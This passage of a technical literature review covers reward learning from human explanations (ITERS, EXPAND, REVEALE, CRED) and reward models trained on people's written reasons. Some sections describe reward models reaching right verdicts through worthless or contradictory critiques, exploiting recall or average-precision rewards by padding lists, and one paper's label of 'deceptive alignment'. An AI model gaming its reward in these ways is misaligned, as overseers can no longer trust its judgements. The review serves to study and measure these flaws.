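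The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. The annotation loss uses gradients, which measure how much the predicted reward would change if the state or action changed slightly. For each step, a program averages the gradients over 16 slightly altered copies and adds up their absolute values. If the result is g, the model's estimate that the step is important is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

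The penalty is −log(p) if the person marked the step and −log(1 − p) if not. A step with g = 2 has a p of about 0.88, so the penalty is 0.13 if marked and 2.13 if unmarked. With g = 0, the penalty is 0.69 either way. Training therefore makes the reward model more sensitive to changes at marked steps and less sensitive elsewhere. The structural loss penalises large values of g at every step, because people usually mark only a few. Karalus also softens the marks slightly, so the model does not have to match them exactly.

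Sensitivity is an imperfect measure of importance. Under Rule V, the cleaning robot loses 1 whenever it passes close to the vase. That moment can decide which run its owner prefers. But if the robot is already close, moving it a centimetre doesn't change the reward, so the gradient there is zero. To match her mark, the reward model would have to make the reward depend on small movements she doesn't care about.

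A wrong mark should do less harm here than in ITERS because it affects only one comparison, and the preference loss, which has four times the weight of the annotation loss, can counteract it.

Karalus tested the method on three simulated bodies that learn to move, called Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each agent trained for two million steps with a budget of 700 comparisons, and he ran each condition ten times. With marks, agents learned faster on average in all three environments, but the gain was conclusive only in Hopper because the confidence intervals overlapped in the other two. Agents trained without marks eventually reached the same reward. When he repeated the experiments with five kinds of flawed feedback from a standard benchmark, marks helped significantly in several cases.

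A simulated oracle supplied all the feedback. It chose between trajectories using the true reward function, and it marked the important steps by applying a gradient-based method to a policy that had already learned the task. The marks therefore came from gradients, the same kind of quantity that the annotation loss tries to match. People watching a simulated leg hop would probably mark different steps, and Karalus describes no test with errors in the marks themselves.

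The simulated choices may differ from people's. A person might reject a trajectory that ends with the body about to fall, even if it has earned more reward than the alternative up to that point. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare whole trajectories instead of short pieces to reduce the effect of wrong assumptions about how people choose.

Karalus accepts that the oracle is a weakness, but argues that it allows enough runs for sound statistics, which a study with a few participants would not. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that accurate marks can speed up learning, but not of the claim that they save human effort, because an oracle takes no time to find the important steps, never tires and never overlooks one. A person might have to examine 100 steps for each comparison, and the extra time could cancel out the saving.

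### Explanations from people

ITERS extends an earlier method, EXPAND, which its developers did test with people. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), a trainer watches an agent play a video game, labels its actions good or bad, and marks the parts of the image that matter. A program blurs the rest of the image to different degrees and gives each blurred version the same label as the original. Training also penalises the agent if blurring changes its estimates of how good each action is. The agent learns directly from the labels, so EXPAND has no separate model of the trainer.

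In most of the experiments, the feedback came from an oracle, with trained agents judging the actions and hand-written programs marking the relevant parts of the image. In three of the five games, EXPAND reached a given level of performance with at least 30% fewer samples than methods that used only good-or-bad feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than one of those methods. Blurring or cropping images without regard to the marks did not help, and sometimes made learning worse. This comparison, which the ITERS experiments lack, suggests that the benefit came from the marks and not just from having more images.

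Guan and colleagues also tried training agents to match the marks directly, with a loss similar in purpose to Karalus's annotation loss. These agents failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. Karalus may have had more success because he applied his loss to a reward model, which learns from fixed labels, while Guan and colleagues applied theirs to the agent, whose training is less stable.

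In the test with people, trainers had up to 30 minutes to teach an agent the racing game Enduro. They gave an average of 2,405 labels without explanations or 2,026 with them, so each explained label took about 19% longer. Agents trained with explanations performed significantly better after the same amount of human time. This is the fairest comparison in any of these studies, though it covers one game and three runs of each method.

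Explaining feedback was also unusually quick in Enduro. Software had already outlined the cars and lanes, so trainers only had to remove the irrelevant outlines, and each label applied to about 1.8 seconds of play. Writing a rule for ITERS or marking individual steps in Hopper would probably take longer.

Tests with people are feasible in Hopper too. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) asked participants to rate recorded trajectories from Hopper and from Reacher, another simulated control task. The researchers trained a separate reward function on each participant's ratings, then used it to train agents. The study took each participant about an hour, including instructions and questionnaires. Participants did not explain their ratings, but researchers could use the same format to compare an hour of plain ratings with an hour of explained ones.

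*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent successor to ITERS that uses human explanations. Human annotators compared 350 pairs of runs by a simulated off-road robot, choosing the better run in each pair and selecting reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A neural network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The two predictions share a hidden layer, so learning the reasons can change how the network calculates rewards. As in ITERS, the researchers weighted the network's predicted reward and added it to the reward from the environment.

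They compared this model with versions trained without reasons. Some versions also used regularisation, a penalty on rewards that are very large or change abruptly between steps. Three annotators then compared runs without knowing which policy produced them.

| Weight of the learned reward | Training of the reward model | Runs that reached the goal safely | Runs that annotators preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
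| 0.1 | Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| | Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| | Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| | All three | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| | Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| | Choices and regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| | All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices roughly doubled or tripled the share of runs that the annotators preferred. Regularisation did at least as well without any human effort, and adding reasons to it did not improve the runs further in the annotators' judgement. The differences in safe arrivals are less certain. The reported spreads are consistent with 60 attempts per version, which would make 78.3% only seven more successes than 66.7%.

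Nayak and colleagues conclude that reasons help but that regularisation is a strong alternative. Their reward model may have learned erratic rewards from only 350 comparisons without reasons, and adding either reasons or regularisation could have made those rewards more stable. If so, better training on choices alone might also provide part of the benefit attributed to explanations in other studies. Future studies should therefore tune and regularise the model trained without explanations as carefully as the one trained with them.

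## Using explanations and counterfactuals to choose what to ask a person

Researchers can also use fewer human labels without a stand-in model, by choosing more carefully what to ask people. Explanations and counterfactuals help with this choice because they reveal where several reward functions fit the existing data but score new cases differently.

With REVEALE, people judge explanations of a learned reward function, while with CRED they compare trajectories that different candidate reward functions would favour. Both worked well in simulation, and CRED also worked with people. After six questions, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 in one task and 0.78 in another. But these tasks had only a few features, and the researchers had listed all of them in advance.

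### A car that has never met a dog on its own

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, describe a self-driving car that learns from recorded drives. The drivers always stop for a person walking dogs, and no dog ever appears without a person. Four reward functions fit these drives:

- R1 rewards stopping for pedestrians and ignores dogs.
- R2 rewards stopping for pedestrians with dogs.
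- R3 rewards stopping for pedestrians or dogs.
- R4 rewards stopping for any object, including leaves and plastic bags.

The intended reward function is R3, but the car could just as easily learn R2 and fail to stop for a stray dog. More driving data from the same streets would not prevent this.

To find such faults, REVEALE uses feature attribution, a kind of explanation that scores how much each feature of a state influences the reward. A tester picks a state from the existing data, such as a person with a dog, and asks for an explanation of its reward. If the score for dogs is close to zero, the tester can foresee the problem with stray dogs, even though the data contain none.

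The tester then rejects the explanation. The program picks another reward function that fits the data and shows that function's explanation of the same state, and the tester chooses the better of the two explanations. The program updates the reward function and repeats the tests until the tester accepts every explanation.

Mahmud and colleagues tried three kinds of attribution: LIME, the gradient of the reward, and saliency maps, which show the size of the gradient without its sign.

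### How an answer changes the reward function

The program starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, based on ranked trajectories and the Bradley-Terry formula. It then takes the tester's answers into account:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) × P(D | R) × P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function, D is the set of ranked trajectories, and C is the set of answers about explanations. P(C | R) is zero if R conflicts with any answer, and it is the same positive number for all other candidates. If the tester prefers explanation 1 to explanation 2, R conflicts with that answer unless its own explanation is closer to explanation 1 than to explanation 2.

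Suppose each explanation consists of three weights, for pedestrians, dogs and harmless objects, and the tester prefers (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0). This preference eliminates the candidate (1, 0.3, 0) but keeps (1, 0.8, 0). It also keeps (1, 1, 1), which stops for plastic bags as well, so the tester needs at least one more question to eliminate that candidate.

Under this rule, a single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the right reward function. Accepting a wrong explanation is worse, because the program treats an accepted explanation as exactly right. The gradient of a linear reward function is its list of weights, so a tester who glances at a plausible list and accepts it fixes every weight relative to the others.

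For neural networks, Mahmud and colleagues use a more forgiving rule. They train the network on two losses:

total loss = preference loss + λ × explanation loss

explanation loss = −log(exp(−αd₁) / (exp(−αd₁) + exp(−αd₂)))

Here d₁ is the distance from the network's explanation to the one the tester preferred, d₂ is the distance to the other one, and α and λ are constants. With α = 1 and distances of 0.2 and 0.8, the explanation loss is 0.44. If the tester had chosen the other explanation, the loss would be 1.04. A wrong answer trains the network toward the worse explanation, but other answers can correct this.

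### How quickly the answers reduce ambiguity

Mahmud and colleagues measure ambiguity by the volume of weight vectors that remain possible. They prove that a single exact explanation from the person removes all ambiguity about a linear reward function. This is true almost by definition, because the person has written down the weights, and someone who can do that has little need for reward learning. An exact saliency map gives the sizes of the weights but not their signs, so with five features it leaves up to 32 possible weight vectors.

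For the more realistic case, in which the tester chooses between two explanations, they give the number of random pairs needed to remove x% of the ambiguity:

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

By this formula, four pairs remove at least 90% of the volume and seven remove at least 99%. It assumes every answer halves the remaining volume on average. The researchers caution that real explanations may not be random, but the formula overestimates the reduction even when they are random.

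The problem is easiest to see with two features, where the weights can be represented as a direction on a circle. The first answer rules out half the circle. A second random question usually splits the remaining half unevenly, and the right direction is more likely to lie in the larger part. On average, a third of the circle remains after two answers, compared with the quarter that the formula predicts. After seven, an eighth remains, while the formula predicts less than 1%. The error shrinks as the number of features grows. With any number of features, questions that split the remaining candidates evenly halve the ambiguity each time, which is the main argument for choosing questions actively.

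### Results in five simulated tasks

The training data in each task contained something misleading, which the test environments exposed. The baseline learned from ranked trajectories alone. REVEALE also received the tester's choices between explanations, 64 in the three tasks with linear rewards and 256 in the other two. The table gives average rewards over 60 random datasets.

| Task | Problem in the training data | Trajectories only | With gradients | With saliency maps | Best possible |
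| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaterWorld | Water is always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Dogs appear only with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | Lava never appears | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | Roads with good phone reception have more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | Coins and enemies have fixed colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

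With gradients, REVEALE reached or nearly reached the best possible reward in every task except AVNav, where it closed about two thirds of the gap. The baseline's predictions stopped improving after 128 trajectories in the linear tasks and 1,024 in the others.

The type of explanation mattered a great deal. In DogWalk, saliency maps made the average reward far worse, although Mahmud and colleagues conclude that any of their explanations improves on trajectories alone. The tester can see from a saliency map that dogs matter, but not whether the car gains or loses reward because of them.

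The size of the benefit also depends on how badly the data mislead the baseline. In *REVEALE* (2023), a workshop paper by the same researchers, the baseline trained on trajectories alone earned 33.30 out of a possible 35.00 in CoinRush. It earned nothing in the later version of the task.

Mahmud and colleagues report no tests with people. One weakness of their baseline is that its extra trajectories came from the same misleading source. A stronger baseline would get a few comparisons designed to resolve the ambiguity, such as one between a car that stops for a stray dog and a car that drives on. Anyone could make that comparison without interpreting attribution scores.

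### Comparing what different candidates would do

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, generate comparisons of this kind automatically. Their counterfactuals are hypothetical preferences: the program asks what the robot should do if a given set of weights were the person's true ones. It assumes a linear reward function and maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible weights. To find the next question, it follows these steps:

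1. It samples many sets of weights from the belief and keeps a few that differ as much as possible.
2. For each set, it finds a trajectory with a high reward, using reinforcement learning or direct optimisation.
3. It calculates how much information each pair of trajectories would provide and keeps the best pair.
4. It repeats these steps in other simulated environments, for instance with grass in place of gravel, and asks the person about the best pair overall.

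A search method called Bayesian optimisation chooses which environments to try by predicting from earlier results which ones are promising. After each answer, the program updates its belief.

The information from a question is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

H(w) is the entropy of the current belief about the weights, and the last term is the entropy expected after the answer. Suppose a delivery robot's user dislikes either grass or long routes, with equal probability, and chooses the better route 90% of the time.

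| Route A | Route B | Chance of A if she dislikes grass | Chance of A if she dislikes long routes | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, paved | Short, grassy | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Short, paved | Long, grassy | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Almost the same as B | Almost the same as A | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the first row, the answer depends on which preference she has. In the second, she will probably choose A either way. In the third, she is equally likely to give either answer, whichever preference she has. The criterion therefore tends to avoid questions that people find hard to answer.

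The second row also shows how CRED's goal differs from that of Wehner and colleagues, whose search favoured pairs with very different rewards under one known reward function. Such pairs can help a reader understand that function, but CRED learns nothing from them if every candidate reward function ranks them the same way.

### Results with simulated and real users

Tung and colleagues compared CRED with two baselines. One applies the same criterion to a fixed collection of random trajectories. The other trains a policy on the average of the current belief and adds random actions to vary the trajectories.

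With ten simulated users, the average correlation between CRED's learned rewards and the true rewards reached 0.998 in a moon-landing game, 0.979 in a task where a robot arm carries coffee over a cluttered table, and 0.906 in a delivery task. The average passed 0.95 within four questions in the game and within ten in the coffee task. The policy-based baseline levelled off at around 0.6.

Environment design and hypothetical preferences seem to work mainly in combination. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) tested an earlier version of the method in a grid world. Policies trained on its learned rewards fell 0.70% short of the best possible reward on average. Without environment design, the shortfall was 4.54%, no better than the 4.43% for random trajectories. This may be because very different preferences can lead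 to similar routes in a single environment. The paper also reports a 97% reduction in the shortfall on street maps, but the best baseline there was already within 0.33% of the optimum.

In the 2026 study, 25 people tried CRED and two alternatives, answering six questions per task. One alternative was the policy-based baseline, and the other chose from random trajectories in randomly varied environments.

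| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Policy-based baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant except against random trajectories in the coffee task. In simulation, random trajectories in random environments were competitive with CRED in the delivery task, so the human study is important evidence in CRED's favour. People found those trajectories harder to compare, a difficulty simulated users don't have.

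Participants answered according to preferences the researchers gave them. The researchers told them to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, then compared the learned rewards with weights the researchers had chosen. In the delivery task, these weights were −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −1 for path length. Participants heard only that grass might be less energy efficient, so they had to guess how much it mattered. Some of the gap between 0.78 and 1 may therefore come from the instructions rather than the method.

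### Telling people what to look at

A robot can also use an explanation to direct a person's attention. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people guide a robot arm by hand as it carries a mug. The program checks how much each feature varies across their demonstrations. If the mug always stays upright but its distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not have been paying attention to the laptop. The robot then tells the person it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for new demonstrations.

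Merker and colleagues tested these requests on 12 people, with the robot always naming the right feature. On a normalised scale, the learned reward function improved by 0.021 with the explanation and got worse by 0.018 without guidance. Most of this gain seems to come from how the program used the new demonstrations. After an explanation, it assumed that people had focused on the named feature, so it gave that feature more weight. Without this weighting, the reward function got worse by 0.017 even with explanations. When the researchers applied it in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanations also did not significantly reduce workload, and only five of the 12 participants liked the version with explanations best.

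*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same researchers, applies this idea to comparisons. The program keeps what it learned about features that people demonstrated well and starts without assumptions about those they neglected. It then asks about the neglected features and tells the person to focus on them. In simulation, the revised starting belief beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% with few questions. In a study with people, the starting belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned rewards, and they worked better together.

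This method assumes that people follow the instruction completely. If the robot asks about distance from a bystander, but the user chooses a trajectory because it keeps the cup upright, the program will wrongly treat the choice as a preference about distance.

### What the questions cost compared with a stand-in

The methods need very different amounts of human input. The last column is based on half a minute per answer, which may be too little for comparing explanations.

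| Method | Answers used in the experiments | Source of the answers | Time at half a minute each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRED | 6 per task | People | 3 minutes |
| REVEALE, linear rewards | 64, plus 128 ranked trajectories | Simulation | 32 minutes, plus the rankings |
| REVEALE, neural networks | 256, plus 1,024 ranked trajectories | Simulation | About 2 hours, plus the rankings |
| Nayak and colleagues' reward model | 350 comparisons with reasons | People | About 3 hours |

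The table leaves out ITERS because counting its marks would ignore the time spent watching runs. It also leaves out Wehner and colleagues' proxy-human model because that model used no human answers.

CRED takes only three minutes mainly because its tasks are small. However good the questions are, six choices provide at most six bits, enough to distinguish 64 equally likely reward functions. That can narrow down four or five weights considerably, but it is too little to teach a neural network what makes an answer helpful.

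Choosing questions by information gain can still help with larger models. Information gain is hard to calculate for a neural network because the program has to sample many plausible versions of the network, so earlier researchers mostly used linear models. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, sample with less computation by varying the network's parameters in only a few directions. On simulated control tasks, their method needed no more labels than four common alternatives, and sometimes fewer.

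Collecting training data for a stand-in takes a lot of work, but each further judgement takes almost none. CRED, by contrast, has to optimise several trajectories in many environments to find each question, and Tung and colleagues name this computation as a limitation. A person then has to answer each question. The extra work is worthwhile when every user has different preferences, because a stand-in trained on one user's choices may be wrong for the next.

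The two approaches also overlap. Once the questions stop, CRED's learned reward function scores trajectories in the person's place, as any other reward model does. CRED needs fewer training labels because it selects which ones to collect, and developers could select labels for other stand-ins in the same way.

### When the questions mislead

REVEALE depends on people who can tell a good attribution from a bad one, but many participants in Chen and colleagues' pilot studies could not interpret importance scores correctly. Judging whether dogs should affect a car's decisions is easier than predicting a model's output, but it becomes harder when there are dozens of features or the features have no everyday meaning.

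Even a careful tester can accept a bad reward function, because a gradient describes only small changes around one state. Suppose a neural network multiplies two inputs, one for pedestrians and one for dogs, each 1 if present and 0 if not. When a pedestrian is present, the gradient for dogs is 1, so the explanation correctly shows that dogs matter. But the product is 0 without a pedestrian, so the car then has no reason to stop for a dog. In the paper's example, the tester can spot this problem because "pedestrian with dog" is a separate feature with its own score, but a developer would have to suspect the problem already to include that feature.

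CRED depends on a feature list that contains everything the person cares about. Suppose a user wants the delivery robot to avoid a school, but the program considers only path length and terrain. If the roads near the school are asphalt, her answers will suggest that she dislikes asphalt. When the program shows her a map with grass near the school instead, she will still avoid that route, and the program will treat the conflicting answers as noise or adjust the weight for grass. Its uncertainty can keep shrinking even when the weights are wrong, so low uncertainty doesn't prove that the program has learned what she wants.

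REVEALE has the same limitation, but its testers see the list of features and may notice that the school is missing, while CRED's users see only trajectories. Developers could check for missing features by setting aside a few comparisons, including some between routes that differ only in ways the list leaves out. If the user consistently prefers one of two routes that the learned reward function scores equally, the list is incomplete.

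## Reward models trained on people's written reasons

The delivery robot's user could have revealed the missing feature by writing "keep it away from the school". Several teams have used similar written reasons from the HelpSteer3 preference dataset to train reward models that generate their own reasons.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models by rewarding them for giving people's reasons as well as their verdicts. Both models outscored versions trained on verdicts alone, by two to three points on one benchmark and six to nine on another. This is fairly good evidence that training on reasons improves reward models, but weaker evidence that the models judge as people do, because people's stated reasons may not be why they chose as they did, and a language model decided which reasons matched.

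### Verdicts that come with a critique

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, writes a critique and then names the better answer. Early examples are Prometheus, Auto-J and Critique-out-Loud. Writing the critique first lets the model check a fact or count characters before it decides.

Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. With only two possible verdicts, a model can easily reach the right one after a worthless critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing models' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. Among correct verdicts, the critique didn't match the human one 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for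 a specialised reward model with seven billion parameters. Such mismatches were rare in mathematics because few wrong derivations end in the right number.

A critique can even contradict the verdict. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that their model wrote that the second answer was better and then chose the first. They added a bonus for critiques whose reasoning agreed with the verdict, as judged by a second language model, but gave it only when the verdict was correct. The bonus discourages contradictions, but a critique can receive it without being true or resembling anything a person said.

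### From reviewers' comments to a checklist

Wang, Liu and colleagues measure what share of people's reasons a model gives, and call this rationale consistency. The test has four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the reviewers' comments on a pair of answers into atomic reasons, each a single specific point that the answers can confirm. It merges duplicates and drops vague or conflicting remarks.
2. The model under test lists five reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict.
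3. Another language model looks for each human reason in the model's list and scores the match from 0 to 1. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason, so a broad complaint such as "ignores the instructions" cannot count three times.
4. The total match score, divided by the number of human reasons, is the model's score for that pair. Rationale consistency is the average over all pairs.

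The researchers applied this to 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, split equally among general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. They inspected 93 of the checklists by hand and judged them faithful to the comments. They kept only pairs with three to seven reasons, and the average was 4.37. A model limited to five reasons can score at most 0.71 on a pair with seven.

In one example, a user wants advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. People preferred answer B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini.

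| Human reason | In o3's list? | In o3-mini's list? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A never names the product | yes | no |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | no | no |
| A exceeds 100 characters | yes | no |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | yes | no |

o3 scores 0.75 and o3-mini scores 0. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length of either answer.

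### Similar verdicts, different reasons

Across 19 language models, those with more accurate verdicts generally also gave more of the human reasons, but models with similar accuracy could differ widely in their reasons. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly higher on rationale consistency than GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, although all six were about equally accurate in their verdicts. The rationale consistency of o3-mini was almost 50% below that of o3.

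Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually describes an AI system that pretends to share its developers' goals. This test gives no evidence that o3-mini was pretending, and it may have judged by superficial features instead.

Even the best models scored only about 0.4, which the researchers take as a sign that language models cannot yet replace people as a source of reasons. But they don't report what a person would score. The checklists pool the comments of several reviewers, and one person would miss some of the others' points. In a published example about a television series, the checklist has four reasons. The first reviewer's comments contain two of them and the other two reviewers' contain one each, so the three would get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 if scored like the models. This is only one example, and the paper abridges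 the comments, so the reviewers may have made more of the points. Still, 0.4 could be close to what one careful reviewer would score.

### A reward for reasons and verdicts

To train a reward model on the checklists, Wang, Liu and colleagues use average precision, a measure from the study of search engines. Take each position in the model's list that holds a matched reason, and calculate the share of reasons up to that point that match. Add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. Then multiply by the outcome reward:

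reward = average precision × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Suppose there are three human reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of matching reasons is 1/1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third, so average precision is (1 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.56.

| Positions of matched reasons | Verdict | Average precision | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
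| 1, 2 and 3 | right | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | right | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | wrong | 0.56 | 0 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | right | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 2 | right | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2 and 10 | right | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| none | right | 0 | 0 |

For each pair of answers, the model writes eight judgements, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

The researchers chose average precision so that the model would put its core reasons first. This metric gives a higher score to lists that put the reasons people mentioned above those they didn't. But the human checklist doesn't rank reasons by importance, so a trivial fault at the top scores as high as a decisive one.

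The reward can also rise when most of the added reasons are useless. In the last two rows with two or more matches, adding seven useless reasons and then a third match raises it from 0.67 to 0.77. A useless reason at the end of the list never lowers the reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't limit the length of the list during training, but they do in tests, so padding cannot inflate the consistency scores they report.

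Wang, Wang and colleagues use a more lenient formula. A wrong verdict scores 0 and a right one scores 1, plus a bonus if its main points resemble those in the human critique. They measure resemblance by F1, which also falls when the model adds points that people didn't make. They avoided recall, which counts only how many human points the model covers, because it tends to encourage models to exploit the score. Average precision can be exploited in the same way, by adding extra points at the end of the list.

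### What training on reasons improved

The main experiment compares models whose training differs only in the reward. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect small differences in quality without being influenced by style. JudgeBench tests models on harder questions of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
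| | Verdicts and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| | Verdicts and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The JudgeBench scores are consistent with a test of 350 pairs, which would make the gains 32 pairs for the smaller model and 22 for the larger. With one result per model, the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain, but the direction is the same in all four comparisons.

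Wang, Liu and colleagues then used the larger reward models to train a chat model and tested it on Arena Hard v2, where a language model compares answers. On creative writing, the chat model scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the reward model trained only on verdicts, and 69.1% with the one also trained on reasons. On hard prompts, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the confidence intervals of the last two overlap.

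An ablation shows why the reward needs both parts. When the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own list. Rewarding verdicts alone made the reasons worse than they had been before training:

| Rationale consistency | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdicts only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

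The creative writing test uses 207 pairs with comments from a different group of reviewers. On this test, training on reasons prevented a decline but added little to the original score. Much of the larger gain on HelpSteer3 may therefore come from learning what its reviewers tend to mention.

Some of the change in the critiques may also come from how GPT-5 builds the checklists. Its instructions for HelpSteer3 are to keep only faults and ignore neutral statements. After verdicts-only training, 62% of the model's reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18% before. With reasons in the reward, the share fell to 0.05%. One-sided praise is often a poor reason, but a model trained on lists of faults would stop praising answers even when they deserved it.

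### Predicting the score when nobody wrote a reason

Most preference datasets record which response was preferred but not why. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore train another stand-in, MetaRM, which reads a critique and predicts the reward the critique would get if compared with a human one. MetaRM learns from HelpSteer3 and then scores critiques for pairs that have no human critique.

Without updates, MetaRM became less accurate during training because the reward model's critiques became less like the ones MetaRM had learned from. Updating it at each step with new critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs kept it accurate. The results were then about as good as with human critiques for every pair, at least on data similar to the training set. Giving the bonus only where human critiques exist is simpler, but it did worse than giving no bonus.

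With the bonus, the seven-billion-parameter model agreed with HelpSteer3's human labels 73.8% of the time, compared with 71.3% without it. The model's listed scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4% with the bonus, although the paper reports 64.8%. The version without the bonus averaged 61.6%, so the gain is about 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The researchers also used each version to train a chat model. Four language-model judges preferred answers from the chat model trained using the version with the bonus 52% of the time and answers from the other 39% of the time, although the first model's answers were shorter.

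The improved agreement on HelpSteer3 matters because Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment didn't show a similar improvement. During training, their reward model that also learned from reasons matched the human verdicts about as often as the one that didn't. Its gains were on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test whether a model can spot errors. That skill is valuable, but a model can improve at it without getting closer to people's preferences.

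### Reasons written to fit a known preference

A model can also write the reasons when people gave only their choices. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairs of AI-generated images. A teacher model with 32 billion parameters sees the request, both images and the human preference, and writes a justification that covers qualities such as realism and faithfulness to the request. The researchers then show the teacher the justification without the preference, and keep it only if the teacher can tell from it which image people chose, which happens about 72% of the time. A student model with eight billion parameters learns to write such justifications and scores without seeing the preference.

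The method treats the reason as a hidden variable. Let x be the request and images, y the preference and z a reason. The training aims to raise the right-hand side of this inequality:

log P(y | x) ≥ E[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

Here q is the teacher's distribution of reasons when it is given the preference, and E is an average over reasons from q. The first term is high when the reasons predict the preference, which is the purpose of the filter. KL measures how much two distributions differ. It is low when the student, which isn't given the preference, would write the same reasons as the teacher.

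Wang, Wei and colleagues compared this with plain distillation, in which a student of the same size learns from the same amount of the teacher's output, but the teacher doesn't see the human preferences. The table shows how often each model's verdict matched the human one.

| Benchmark | Plain distillation | RationalRewards | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, new images | 57.4% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
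| Multimodal RewardBench 2, edited images | 65.6% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| EditReward-Bench | 56.8% | 66.2% | 64.2% |
| GenAI-Bench, new images | 59.3% | 69.8% | 66.9% |
| GenAI-Bench, edited images | 62.8% | 80.1% | 76.3% |

The student beats plain distillation by 4.7 to 17.3 points and slightly outperforms its own teacher. Wang, Wei and colleagues credit the structured reasons, but their student also benefited from about 80,000 human preferences, which the plain version never used. The comparison shows that human preferences and filtering help, but not how much the reasons add. Measuring that would require comparing the student with a model of the same size trained on the same preferences without reasons.

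The filter can also miss false justifications, because the prompt for this check contains the text of the justification but not the images. The text names a winner for each aspect, so a justification that praises a sunset missing from the image can pass if it favours the right image. The filter does remove justifications that favour the wrong image, including some that give false reasons.

RationalRewards still works well as a training signal. Training the image generator FLUX.1-dev with it raised the average score over ten categories of a benchmark from 61.0 to 67.9. The average was 64.6 when the larger teacher acted as judge and 60.1 with a reward model that gives only numbers. The paper reports an overall score of 70.3 for the best version, which doesn't match its category scores. The numbers-only model also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons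 either.

### Do the reasons have to come from people?

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, argue that agreement with a human reason is the wrong target. A critique can differ from the human one and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on false claims. Their method, DeCert, uses language models to score a critique in three respects:

- whether the answers support its claims
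- whether it covers the differences that matter
- whether the verdict follows from what it has established

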